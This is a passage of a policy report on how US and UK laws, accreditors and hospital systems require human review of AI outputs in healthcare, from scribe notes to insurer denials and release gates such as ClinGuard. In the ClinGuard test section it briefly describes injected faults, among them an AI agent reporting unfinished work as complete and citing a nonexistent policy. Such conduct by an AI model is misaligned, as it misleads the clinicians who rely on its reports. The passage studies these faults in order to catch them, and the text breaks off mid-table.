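Texas regulates the person who uses the software. Senate Bill 1188, in force since 1 September 2025, lets health care practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on a diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record. They may do so only if they act within the scope of their licence, no other law prohibits the use, and they review all records created with AI. They must also tell their patients that they use AI.

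The duty to review was stricter when Senator Lois Kolkhorst introduced the bill. Her original *S.B. No. 1188* would have required practitioners to review all information obtained through AI "to ensure the accuracy of the information for that patient" before entering it in the record. A later version, summarised in the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, would have required them to review AI-created records to ensure that the data was "accurate and properly managed", but no longer specified when. The Texas Legislature's enacted *S.B. No. 1188* requires review in a manner "consistent with medical records standards developed by the Texas Medical Board", the state's regulator of doctors.

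| | Introduced bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI covered | Diagnostic "or other purposes" | Diagnostic purposes |
| What the practitioner reviews | All information obtained through AI | All records created with AI |
| Standard | Accuracy for that patient | The medical board's record standards |
| Timing | Before entry in the record | Not stated |
| Telling patients | No duty | Duty to disclose |

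The bill as introduced would have made a release gate a legal requirement. For the steroid note, the doctor would have had to check that 50 mg was right for this patient before the figure entered the record. The enacted law may not cover the note, since a scribe that only transcribes a conversation is hard to describe as AI used for diagnosis. If the scribe also suggested a diagnosis, the duty to review would apply, but the statute does not specify when the doctor must carry out the review.

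The final wording lets the medical board adapt the duty to different specialties without new legislation. Its defenders could also argue that little was lost, because record standards already call for doctors to keep accurate records. But a patient who complains about an unchecked output now has to rely on standards outside the statute, whereas the introduced bill set both the test and the deadline.

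The word "records" also may not cover every output. A sepsis score that the software saves in the patient's chart is arguably a record created with AI, but a flag that only moves a scan up the radiologist's worklist may not be. If the software misses a bleed, there is no flag that could count as a record.

### Penalties without a known case

The state health commission or the relevant licensing agency must investigate any credible allegation that someone has broken the Texas law. The agency may take disciplinary action, including suspending or revoking a licence, after three or more violations. The bill as introduced would have allowed discipline after one violation and removed offenders from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

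The state attorney general may seek a court order to stop a violation, along with civil penalties of up to:

- $5,000 for each negligent violation in a year;
- $25,000 for each knowing or intentional violation in a year;
- $250,000 for each violation in which the offender knowingly or intentionally used protected health information for financial gain.

The two lower limits apply regardless of how long a violation continues during the year. The statute does not specify whether a doctor who signs 1,000 AI-drafted assessments without reading them has committed 1,000 violations or a single continuing one. At the negligent rate, the maximum penalty would be $5 million for 1,000 violations and $5,000 for one. The statute does not give patients a right to sue.

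An investigator would also need evidence that the doctor had not reviewed the record. The AI section does not require software to log how long a draft was open, whether the doctor scrolled to the end or what the doctor changed. A signature may be the only evidence, and it would usually favour the doctor.

The attorney general has enforced the same chapter of Texas law in disputes about parents' access to their children's records, but no public action under the AI-review section had come to light by late 2026. The Texas Attorney General announced an agreement that ended a clinic's policy of restricting parents' access once a child turned twelve. Dark Daily (2026) describes a lawsuit against Epic that cites the same parental-access section. These cases may have been easier to bring because parents can see when an account is locked, whereas an AI recommendation that a doctor never read can look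 the same as one the doctor studied carefully.

### Insurance denials need a human decision

Insurers' software also produces outputs about individual patients, such as a recommendation to stop paying for a nursing-home stay. In *utilisation review*, the insurer decides whether care is medically necessary and therefore covered. Four states have recently passed laws that require human judgment in denials or restrict software's role.

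| Law | In force | Rule for denials |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Only a licensed physician or other competent licensed professional may decide that care is not medically necessary |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination "wholly or partly" |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | An AI algorithm may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity |
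| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | The insurer's medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity |

Nebraska's wording gives insurers the most latitude, because if a reviewer adds a sentence agreeing with the algorithm, the insurer can argue that the algorithm was no longer the sole basis. Arizona requires the medical director to exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. California requires the professional to consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. It also forbids the software to base its determination solely on data about groups of patients.

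Texas SB 815 looks strictest because it bars software from even "partly" making the decision to deny care. If a doctor adopts software's recommendation to deny care, a patient could argue that the software partly made the decision. The insurer would answer that the doctor made the whole decision after reading the recommendation. The law still permits software for administrative support and fraud detection. The state's insurance commissioner may inspect how a reviewer uses automated systems at any time, which matters because a denial letter alone is unlikely to show which part of the reasoning came from the software.

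These laws focus on denials, so an insurer can generally let software approve care without the same individual review. That makes sense as protection against wrongful denials, although an automatic approval can also be wrong. Enforcement is easier than in a clinic because a denial has a date, a written notice and an appeal process, while a doctor's decision not to act on a low risk score often has none of these.

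State law does not protect every insured American, because federal law largely keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and federal rules govern Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits mainly to older people. Medicare Advantage plans must consider the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or other appropriate professional must review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

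None of the four state laws sets a minimum time for the review, so a medical director who opens each file for a few seconds could claim to have reviewed it individually. Two lawsuits that predate these laws show how patients have tried to challenge such brief reviews.

### Lawsuits over Cigna and UnitedHealth

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a system called PxDx, which checks the test or procedure on a claim against the diagnoses Cigna accepts for it. When they did not match, a doctor could sign off the denial without opening the patient's file.

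In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action in federal court in California, patients argue that their plans promised a medical director would judge whether care was necessary, but that Cigna's PxDx software made the decision instead. Cigna says that PxDx is a simple code-matching tool, not AI, that it speeds up payment for routine tests, and that it reviews claims only after patients have received the care. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some claims but let others proceed, including claims that Cigna's use of PxDx conflicted with the plans' wording.

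Cigna's point about timing answers the allegation that the system kept patients from getting care, but not the allegation that a doctor failed to judge the claim. Patients who have already had the test still receive the bill. The patients' argument also depends little on whether PxDx counts as AI, because it would be the same if a clerk had sorted the claims using a printed list.

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* concerns Medicare Advantage patients who needed nursing-home or rehabilitation care after leaving hospital. The software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need such care by comparing the patient with earlier ones. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override treating doctors and pressed staff to keep patients' stays close to the predicted length. They also allege that only a tiny fraction of patients appealed their denials, and that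 more than 90% of the appealed denials were reversed.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says that the tool helps staff, families and caregivers plan what support a patient may need, and that physicians decide on coverage using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the alleged reversal rate does not establish how many unappealed denials were wrong.

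In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law displaced them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed. The plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could ask whether UnitedHealth had kept that promise without deciding whether Medicare should have covered each stay.

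Both cases therefore depend heavily on what the insurers promised in writing. A plan whose documents disclosed automated recommendations might be harder to sue on this theory, even if its doctors spent as little time on each file. The newer state laws could close that gap by requiring a human decision regardless of the contract. Neither ruling decided whether the insurers' reviews were adequate or set a standard for how much attention a reviewer must give.

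Texas is separately investigating UnitedHealth under consumer-protection law. In *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*, Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports that the state demanded evidence in October about alleged practices that kept patients from necessary care, including payments to nursing homes to keep members out of hospital.

### When review removes a warning

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human health care professional. Appointment reminders and bills do not count as clinical information.

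The notice is not required if a licensed or certified human health care professional reads and reviews the message. A doctor who checks an AI-drafted explanation of a blood test can send it without the notice. If the doctor sends it without reading it, leaving out the notice breaks the law, although the patient sees the same unlabelled message in both cases.

This lets hospitals either review each message or label it. That choice is sensible for a large volume of low-risk messages, but it could encourage a hospital to treat a click as a review to avoid a notice that patients may dislike. The state can discipline doctors and take action against licensed facilities, but to prove a violation it would again need evidence of what the sender did before clicking.

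Practitioners in Texas must tell patients about diagnostic AI even if they review every output. A second Texas law, HB 149, also requires written notice to patients who interact with an AI system during care (Pierce, 2025, *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*). Since January 2026, patients must normally receive this notice by the date of service. The attorney general must give an alleged violator 60 days to fix the problem before suing under HB 149.

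Other states have continued to legislate. In October, *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026) included California and Rhode Island in its list of rules on matters such as AI use, patient consent and bias. Utah has instead waived some licensing rules for an AI prescription-renewal programme. A hospital group that works in several states may therefore have to review an output in one, label it in another and do neither in a third.

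### Federal rules on bias and transparency

Two federal rules from 2024 govern the tools that produce individual outputs. The first implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in federally funded health programmes. It covers *patient care decision support tools*, which include both AI and simpler instruments such as paper flowcharts. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

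If a kidney-function score uses race as an input, the hospital should find that out and consider a response, such as replacing the score, adjusting how clinicians use it or training them to recognise its limits. The rule does not require a clinician to check each patient's score for bias. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity, but the case did not concern decision tools.

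The second rule, HTI-1, concerns transparency in federally certified health-record software. Since January 2025, developers of certified products that supply predictive tools have had to let users see 31 *source attributes*, such as the tool's purpose, training data, known risks, validity and fairness. A doctor could use them to find out, for example, that the developer had not tested a sepsis score on children.

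HTI-1 requires some of the same information as the FDA's fourth criterion. The source attributes that it requires describe the tool, not any one patient's score, and the rule does not require doctors to open them.

In December 2025, the federal health department proposed removing the source-attribute requirement as part of a wider cut to its certification rules, arguing that it burdened developers without enough benefit. Low use would support that argument, but a hospital's AI committee may need the information once, when it chooses a tool, even if doctors never consult it at the bedside. Under the proposal, a hospital would have to negotiate in its contract with the developer to find out which patients a score was trained on.

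## What do accreditors, health services and professional bodies ask of hospitals?

Much of the advice that hospitals receive about overseeing AI has no legal force. The most prominent American example is the September 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission, the country's largest healthcare accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of about 3,000 health systems, technology companies and other organisations. The guidance mostly concerns how a hospital governs its AI systems. NHS England, which leads the health service in England, goes further for ambient scribes, telling clinicians to check every note the software drafts.

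### How voluntary guidance can bind a hospital

The American recommendations are not legally binding, but the Joint Commission could make them hard for hospitals to ignore by adding them to its ordinary accreditation standards. The Commission evaluates more than 23,000 healthcare organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025), and the federal government accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets the conditions for Medicare payment. So far, the Commission has instead offered a separate, voluntary certification.

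A hospital can make a recommendation binding on a manufacturer sooner by writing it into their contract. Insurers can make cover, or its price, depend on similar practices. In a negligence case, the court considers what a reasonably careful clinician or hospital would have done, and a lawyer can offer published guidance as evidence. In the law-firm analysis *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Yoo, Ratican and colleagues expect that accreditors, regulators and professional associations may come to look for compliance with such principles.

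A patient's lawyer can also use a hospital's own policy against it, for example if the policy tells doctors to read every AI draft in full and the doctor who signed for 50 mg of prednisolone did not. This risk gives hospitals a reason to keep their policies vague.

### The seven elements

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI, covers clinical tools such as the bleed detector and administrative ones such as ambient scribes and billing software. It has seven elements.

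| Element | Main recommendations | Does it reach single outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and governance | Written policies, a responsible group with technical expertise, regular reports to the board | No |
| Privacy and transparency | Protect patient data; where appropriate, tell patients when AI directly affects their care | Partly; a notice may concern one patient's care, but nobody has to check the result |
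| Data security and use | Encrypt data, restrict access, limit what vendors do with exported data | No |
| Quality monitoring | Test tools regularly and compare outputs with known parameters | Yes, but to judge the tool |
| Voluntary, blinded reporting | Report safety events confidentially to an independent organisation | Yes, after harm or a near miss |
| Risk and bias assessment | Look for risks and biases before and during use | No; it looks for patterns across patients |
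| Education and training | Teach users each tool's proper use and limits | Indirectly, by preparing reviewers |

Quality monitoring comes closest to routine checking of outputs. A hospital could compare the bleed detector's outputs with known parameters by running it on old scans with confirmed diagnoses and counting the errors. This would show whether the software still works, but not whether a radiologist looked at a particular patient's scan.

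Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to decide how often to monitor a tool based on how close it is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs poorly. Tools that inform clinical decisions need more frequent checks, while hospitals can check documentation tools "periodically". An AI scribe would therefore tend to be checked less often than a sepsis score, although a dose it transcribes wrongly can end up in a prescription. A hospital could check the scribe more often because of that risk.

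Checks for bias have a similar limit. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, lists steps such as requesting the vendor's bias data, testing on local data and auditing regularly. An audit might show that a sepsis score underestimates the risk for older patients, but not which of those patients' scores are too low.

None of the seven elements includes clinician review of an output before it takes effect. The guidance mentions "keeping humans in the decision-making process" only in its rationale for incident reporting. It sets no sample size for monitoring and no error rate at which a hospital should stop using a tool.

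### Human review as a risk rating

In May 2026, CHAI published governance playbooks to help hospitals apply the guidance. More than 150 people working on health AI contributed, according to CHAI (2026). The playbooks cover eight areas: policy, organisational structures, resources, management of AI over its lifetime, risk and impact assessment, data, third parties, and training and feedback. CHAI calls the playbooks' contents "baseline controls" but expects each organisation to interpret them in its own context.

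The risk-rating tool among these materials addresses review of outputs directly. In a presentation for community clinics, CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), one of the factors is whether a human is in the loop:

- The risk is low if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it.
- It is medium if that review is optional.
- It is high if no clinician reviews the output before someone acts on it.

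Other factors include how hard the outputs are to monitor and how much time people have to intervene if one is wrong. A high rating on the human-in-the-loop factor means the tool needs more scrutiny, but it does not oblige the hospital to add a reviewer.

The rating also depends on how the hospital believes its staff work. If a doctor must sign every draft from a scribe, the hospital will probably rate the scribe low on this factor, even if many doctors sign without reading. To find out whether doctors read the drafts, the hospital would need data on what they do with them.

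### What a surveyor can inspect

In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification, which draws on the playbooks. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists five areas: governance; data management; risk and bias reduction; monitoring and validation of safety, effectiveness and responsible use; and transparency, education and training. Any healthcare organisation may apply, even without Joint Commission accreditation.

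The Joint Commission's certification does not validate individual AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A hospital's certificate is therefore no evidence that its bleed detector is accurate. According to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026), assessors may look for written policies on permitted and prohibited uses, a plan for reducing bias, staff training, and support for patient consent and education. These announcements mention no minimum share of outputs that clinicians must review.

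In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system with 18 hospitals, announced that it was the first to earn the certification. Healthcare Dive reports that the process took three weeks, although the system had already used its internal AI governance framework for four years. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, told the publication that many other health systems were preparing to apply.

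Joel Klein, Hackensack Meridian's chief digital and information officer, describes the inspection in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The surveyor used a *tracer*, a method also used in ordinary hospital surveys, picking one AI tool from the inventory and asking for everything connected with it, including the vendor contract, the hospital's evaluation data, the steps taken to introduce the tool, and its risk classification. The surveyor then interviewed people who used the tool, including an emergency nurse who said that staff treat its result as one more data point, like a white blood cell count.

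These interviews are the part of the inspection closest to the individual output. They can reveal that nurses follow a score without thinking or do not know that it exists. The second is realistic, since Healthcare Dive cites a Wolters Kluwer report in which only 27% of clinicians said they knew how their organisation was addressing AI governance. But staff have reason to give a surveyor careful answers, and an interview cannot establish what a nurse did with a particular alert last month. For that, the surveyor would need records of the alert, when someone opened it and what they did next. Klein does not say whether the surveyor examined such records.

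The American College of Radiology has launched an AI accreditation programme for radiology facilities, which will begin with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). It will assess governance, deployment and monitoring. Radiology departments already keep scans and the radiologists' final reports, so a surveyor could compare a sample of AI flags with what the radiologists concluded. It is not yet clear whether the programme will include this.

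### Should small hospitals follow the same rules?

The Joint Commission and CHAI deliberately wrote their guidance so that hospitals could interpret it flexibly and fit it into their existing processes (CHAI, 2025). For *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, Olsen (2026) interviewed Joint Commission leaders about a certification designed for both small rural clinics and major health systems.

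Community clinics often have limited data infrastructure, overstretched compliance staff and little power to negotiate with vendors, according to CHAI's presentation. If the guidance required a dedicated AI committee and a custom monitoring dashboard, an 18-hospital system could comply, but a rural clinic might give up a useful tool or ignore the rule. Christopher Lee, a nurse at UCLA Health who helped develop the playbooks, argues in CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026) that a small hospital can adapt a shared framework even if it can't build one from scratch.

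The downside of this flexibility is that nobody has defined how intensively a hospital should review outputs. A hospital could plausibly claim to follow the guidance whether it has a pharmacist re-check a tenth of AI-drafted medication lists every week or looks at twenty notes once a year.

Small and large hospitals can reasonably have different committees and dashboards, but a hospital's size is a weaker reason to vary how it checks a dose, because 50 mg of prednisolone is as risky for a patient in a village clinic as for one in a teaching hospital. The Joint Commission could let hospitals decide how to organise oversight and still set a minimum for outputs that lead directly to treatment, such as requiring a clinician to read every proposed drug order before its release. Small hospitals have fewer patients and therefore fewer orders to read, so this rule would not burden them much more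 than large ones.

### A check on every draft in England

NHS England set such a minimum for ambient scribes in *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, published in March 2026. It tells users to check the notes every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and they must correct any inaccuracy before the text enters the record. If the scribe has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language may need to check the translation too. The user is responsible and accountable for the accuracy of what goes into the record.

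This is prospective review of single outputs, much like the duty Texas legislators dropped from their bill. But NHS England does not define "meaningful", set a minimum reading time or tell doctors to compare the draft with the transcript. A doctor who checks the steroid note at the end of a long clinic may no longer remember which dose the patient mentioned.

The same guidance lets organisations delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Deletion protects patients' privacy, since a recording can contain much that does not belong in a medical record. It also destroys the best evidence of what the patient said, such as whether a number was fifteen or fifty. A hospital could use the exception to keep a sample of recordings for audit, but it would have to plan this before routine deletion begins.

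Hospitals must also address clinical safety before they introduce a scribe. In the second version of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England tells them to assign a Clinical Safety Officer and complete the documents for DCB0160, the safety standard for organisations that deploy health software. These documents include a hazard log, which records how the product could harm patients, and a safety case, which explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer must meet a companion standard, DCB0129.

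For the scribe, the hazard log might list a wrong dose in a signed note and name the doctor's check as the safeguard. The safety case would have to justify relying on that check. If the hospital has no evidence that its doctors catch wrong doses, the safety case should make that clear. NHS England also expects regular audits of clinical documentation and wants hospitals to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

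NHS England published a third version of the guidance on 29 July 2026. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the update aligns it with new advice on when a scribe counts as a medical device.

### Review as a substitute for device regulation

That advice is *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. Scribes are devices if they support diagnosis or treatment, or if they take automated action, "such as placing orders without clinician review", as HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026) quotes the agency. They are not devices if they are intended solely to transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. The expectation that a clinician will read the draft therefore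 helps to keep the product outside device law.

*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), a joint letter from the two bodies to hospital leaders on the same day, stresses that users must review, validate and approve a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for patient care. It says boards should make sure that lines of accountability are clear, that staff know drafts may be wrong, and that the organisation has considered automation bias. Boards should also secure contractual rights to monitor performance and audit compliance, including when the manufacturer updates its AI model.

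The Royal College of Physicians (RCP), a professional body for doctors, has criticised the MHRA's decision. Suppliers previously had to register a scribe as a Class I device, the lowest risk class, to join the NHS supplier list. The RCP points out that scribes do more than transcribe, because they use generative AI to interpret and prioritise what people say. BMJ's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates also object that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

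A doctor can notice that a dose differs from what the patient said without understanding the software, but cannot judge the scribe's error rate from individual drafts. Class I registration would have helped only a little, because manufacturers in that class generally declare their own compliance. Independent accuracy testing would address the objection more directly.

### The clinician's own responsibility

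The General Medical Council, which licenses UK doctors, also requires them in *Good medical practice* to make sure their records are clear and accurate, a professional duty that predates AI scribes. The council can restrict or remove a doctor's right to practise for serious failings. The duty covers every note a doctor signs, including the steroid note, whether or not the scribe is a medical device.

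This rule applies more directly to individual outputs than any governance committee does, but it puts the burden on the doctor, who has the least control over the conditions of review. If the hospital uses the time the scribe saves to add appointments, doctors may have too little time to check the drafts. The General Medical Council can discipline a doctor who signs a draft without reading it, but not the hospital that set the schedule.

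## How does a hospital hold an output back and record what happened to it?

A doctor may have a duty to check every AI-generated note, but the software determines whether an unchecked note can enter the record. Hospitals can have the software hold each note until a requirement is met, ranging from a signature to a mandatory decision by a named person. They also need a record of what the AI produced and what people did with it, because otherwise nobody can tell afterwards whether the hold worked.

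### Four release gates

The simplest way to hold an output back is to require a signature, as with the steroid note in the earlier example. The software checks only that an authorised person clicked to sign, so it didn't stop the wrong dose of 50 mg.

A *pending order* is somewhat stricter. The pharmacy or laboratory does not act on an AI-prepared order until a clinician with the right permissions signs it. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of medical language models, calls this "draft-and-queue", with the clinician expected to review each action independently. The doctor sees the steroid dose as a separate item instead of a number in the fourth paragraph of a note. The drawback is delay, since the patient doesn't get an antibiotic if nobody signs the order at a shift change.

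In a *rule check*, software compares each output with fixed rules before a clinician sees it and withholds any output that breaks one. One rule might stop any steroid dose more than double the patient's last prescription, which would catch a jump from 15 mg to 50 mg. The check is as reliable at the end of a long clinic as at the start, but it catches only the errors that someone thought to write a rule for. If the patient had no earlier prescription, 50 mg would pass, because doctors do prescribe that dose.

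The strictest gate is *mandatory escalation*. The person using the tool cannot release the output, and the software sends it to a named pharmacist, senior doctor or other specialist, who must decide whether to release it. The hospital needs a deputy for when the specialist is unavailable, and a time limit after which the case moves to someone else.

### Matching the gate to the risk

A hospital that sent every output to its specialists would soon overwhelm them, so the gate has to depend on what the output can do. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, design such a gate for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Their Clinical Harness is a design for software that sits between AI tools and patient care and controls when each tool may run. They have not published code for it or used it with patients.

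The design covers nine AI functions, and review becomes stricter as the consequences grow.

| Output | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Routine advice on bone health | The software may send it, and staff monitor the service; a clinician reviews advice about medication |
| Bone density estimated from a routine CT scan | The software withholds the estimate if the image is poor or the uncertainty too high; a clinician confirms that it matters for the patient |
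| A suggested treatment | The software checks allergies, kidney function and other reasons to avoid a drug; a clinician must approve any new or changed treatment |
| A plan for injecting cement into a fractured vertebra | A surgeon must review and confirm it |
| Guidance during that operation | The surgeon stays in control throughout; the software interrupts and escalates if the predicted risk of a cement leak passes a limit |

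Xu, Bao and colleagues also require every guardrail to have a trigger, a response, an owner and an audit event. For the bone-density tool, the trigger might be a scan taken with settings outside the range the developers tested. The response is to withhold the estimate. The owner might be a named radiologist, and the audit event is a log entry with the scan, the rule version and the time.

A pop-up warning that "results may be inaccurate" may have a trigger, but it has no response, owner or audit event. Without a response, the doctor can click past it. Without an owner, nobody is responsible for fixing a rule that blocks good scans, and without an audit event, nobody knows how often that happens. The owner is probably the easiest part for hospitals to neglect, since a rule keeps running after the person who wrote it has left.

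Stricter gates for riskier outputs can delay urgent care. If the bleed detector held back each flag until a radiologist confirmed it, the patient would wait in the ordinary queue, which the flag is meant to prevent. A hospital can instead let the flag reorder the worklist and put the gate at the diagnosis or treatment. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, a perspective article by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), argues that emergencies still need strong safeguards. It suggests prominent warnings and mandatory double-checks for the most dangerous actions instead of long review steps.

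### One referral through five checks

ClinGuard, the software that Wu and colleagues propose, applies such rules to one action at a time. A language model drafts the action but cannot carry it out. ClinGuard then runs five checks in a fixed order and stops at the first failure.

Their worked example begins when someone orders a patient's discharge to a skilled nursing facility. The language model assembles a referral packet, and ClinGuard takes a time-stamped snapshot of the patient's data. The referral then goes through the checks as follows.

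1. **Scope, privacy and permissions.** ClinGuard checks whether the model may propose this kind of action and use these data. The snapshot points to the patient's active medications, latest creatinine result (a measure of kidney function) and discharge documents. The referral passes.
2. **Evidence.** Every claim in the proposal must point to a source. This one cites the hospital's own referral policy and outside evidence that nursing facilities often cannot give complex infusions. It passes.
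3. **Pathway and policy.** ClinGuard compares the referral with the hospital's rules. The medication list has been reconciled, so that rule passes. But the packet lacks the Preadmission Screening and Resident Review form, a federally required screening for mental illness and intellectual disability. The referral fails, and ClinGuard returns it for revision with an instruction to attach the form.
4. **Completeness and consistency.** The referral reaches this check only after someone supplies the form and the model resubmits it. The packet would also need a workable destination. The example considers two facilities and rejects both, one because nobody has verified that it can provide the care and the other because it is outside the insurer's network.
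5. **Risk and accountability.** ClinGuard checks that the action has a human owner and the required sign-offs. Here a case manager has to approve, and that approval is still pending.

ClinGuard gives the referral a *revise* verdict because staff can fix the missing form, and it drafts a task asking them to do so. If the referral had passed all five checks, it would have received an *approve* verdict. A prohibited action gets a *veto* and goes to a person. ClinGuard also uses *escalate* for cases it cannot resolve. For example, a case goes to the attending physician if a rule depends on whether the patient's circulation is stable, but the blood-pressure readings and the data on supporting drugs are both missing.

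Once the hospital has sent the approved packet, the nursing facility has four hours to acknowledge it. If it does not, ClinGuard alerts the case manager. An ordinary signature gate does not track whether anyone received the referral.

When ClinGuard has to interpret free text, it also requires a minimum confidence, which is 0.9 by default and 0.95 or more for irreversible or urgent actions. Anything below the minimum goes back for revision or to a person. Wu and colleagues describe these minimums as cautious starting values that each hospital should adjust, and have not yet calibrated them on a hospital's own data.

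### What the ClinGuard tests covered

Wu and colleagues demonstrated ClinGuard on retrospective, de-identified hospital records and computer-generated patients, not in live care. They have not built the connection ClinGuard would need to write to a commercial health-record system. Three of them are inventors on a pending patent application that covers the methods.

The checks were tested on proposals deliberately damaged in five ways: removing a required document, citing a policy that did not exist, skipping a step, using out-of-date patient data, or reporting unfinished work as complete. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 damaged proposals based on the artificial patients and 87.4% of 500 based on the hospital records. For four of the five kinds of damage, it caught at least 99%.

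Removing a required document lowered the average because a catch counted only if the check fired on the damaged proposal and not on the original, and the originals already lacked the screening form. A more serious limitation is that Wu and colleagues derived the five faults from ClinGuard's own rules, so the results confirm that the checks work as built but do not show how many naturally occurring mistakes they would catch.

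In a separate test of speed under load, ClinGuard approved none of 674 proposed actions, partly because the data lacked screening forms, insurance records and contact details. It therefore let no errors through, but the test cannot show whether it would approve a sound referral. In a hospital with similar gaps in its data, staff would have to deal with every referral themselves.

In the test, the checks typically took only about a tenth of a second of a roughly 25-second transaction, most of which was spent running the language model. Reliability is a bigger practical concern, because ClinGuard approves nothing if it cannot verify the current policy or write to its log. A broken log server would therefore halt referrals until someone repaired it or staff switched to a manual process. The planned next step is a randomised trial at Duke Health in North Carolina, in which hospital units would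 start using the system at different times.

### Gates in live care

Duke already restricts access to another AI tool. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, which searches one patient's record, answers questions and drafts text, linking each claim to its source. Scout does not diagnose, recommend treatment or place orders. In 11 months, 2,635 users gave it 80,465 tasks. Since July 2026, doctors and other eligible practitioners across Duke's hospitals have been able to use it after completing a training course of about 11 minutes.

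Before Scout answers, software checks that Scout has found supporting evidence. In May 2026, the developers found a flaw in this check. It ran only once, after the component that searches the record had finished. If that component failed partway through, Scout could in principle write an answer without supporting evidence. The developers moved the check to run immediately before Scout answers and added two automated tests that run before every new release.

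An evidence check also cannot show whether the software has interpreted the evidence correctly. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task noticed that the model sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. The developers instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate doses. The model was not yet in clinical use, so no wrong total entered a patient's chart. But a language model may fail to follow an instruction, which makes this a weaker safeguard than a fixed rule.

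Duke adjusts its review to the number of people who will use a saved prompt, such as a standard request for a discharge summary:

- A clinician who keeps a prompt for personal use has to check every output.
- Sharing it with up to about five people requires more than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least five patient cases.
- For about six to 20 people, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs and submit the results for central review.
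- For all eligible users, the prompt needs approval from Duke's governance body and continuing automated checks.

Five cases are so few that a prompt that goes wrong one time in ten still has a 59% chance of passing them all, if each case is scored as pass or fail. By August 2026, clinicians had used 752 saved prompts 15,322 times, but only two of those prompts had completed the full approval process. The clinician's own check was therefore the main safeguard for most of these prompts.

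Yeh and colleagues defend this openness. They report that restricting who could write prompts pushed clinicians to keep them in personal documents, outside any oversight. They prefer to let clinicians write prompts freely, with everything logged and more review as a prompt spreads. This is a reasonable policy for a tool that only searches and drafts, although a wrong dose in a draft can still end up in the record. Their study does not include a complete series of incidents or establish an effect on patient safety, and it comes from the institute that built Scout.

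Outside hospitals, some medical practices use Hyperscribe, an AI scribe that turns conversations into structured chart updates. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can produce only predefined commands, such as adding a diagnosis or preparing a prescription, and that the software checks these against the patient's chart. In experiments, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note had at least one error, mostly output in the wrong format or the wrong type of value. Automatic retries fixed most of these errors. A format check would still accept an incorrect dose of 50 mg of prednisolone, because 50 is a valid number in the right field.

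### What an audit record has to contain

When a wrong output passes a gate, an investigator needs to find out where the error began and who could have stopped it. For the steroid note, the audit record would need to include at least the following.

| Field | For the steroid note | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The audio or transcript, and any chart data the scribe used | Whether the patient said "fifteen" |
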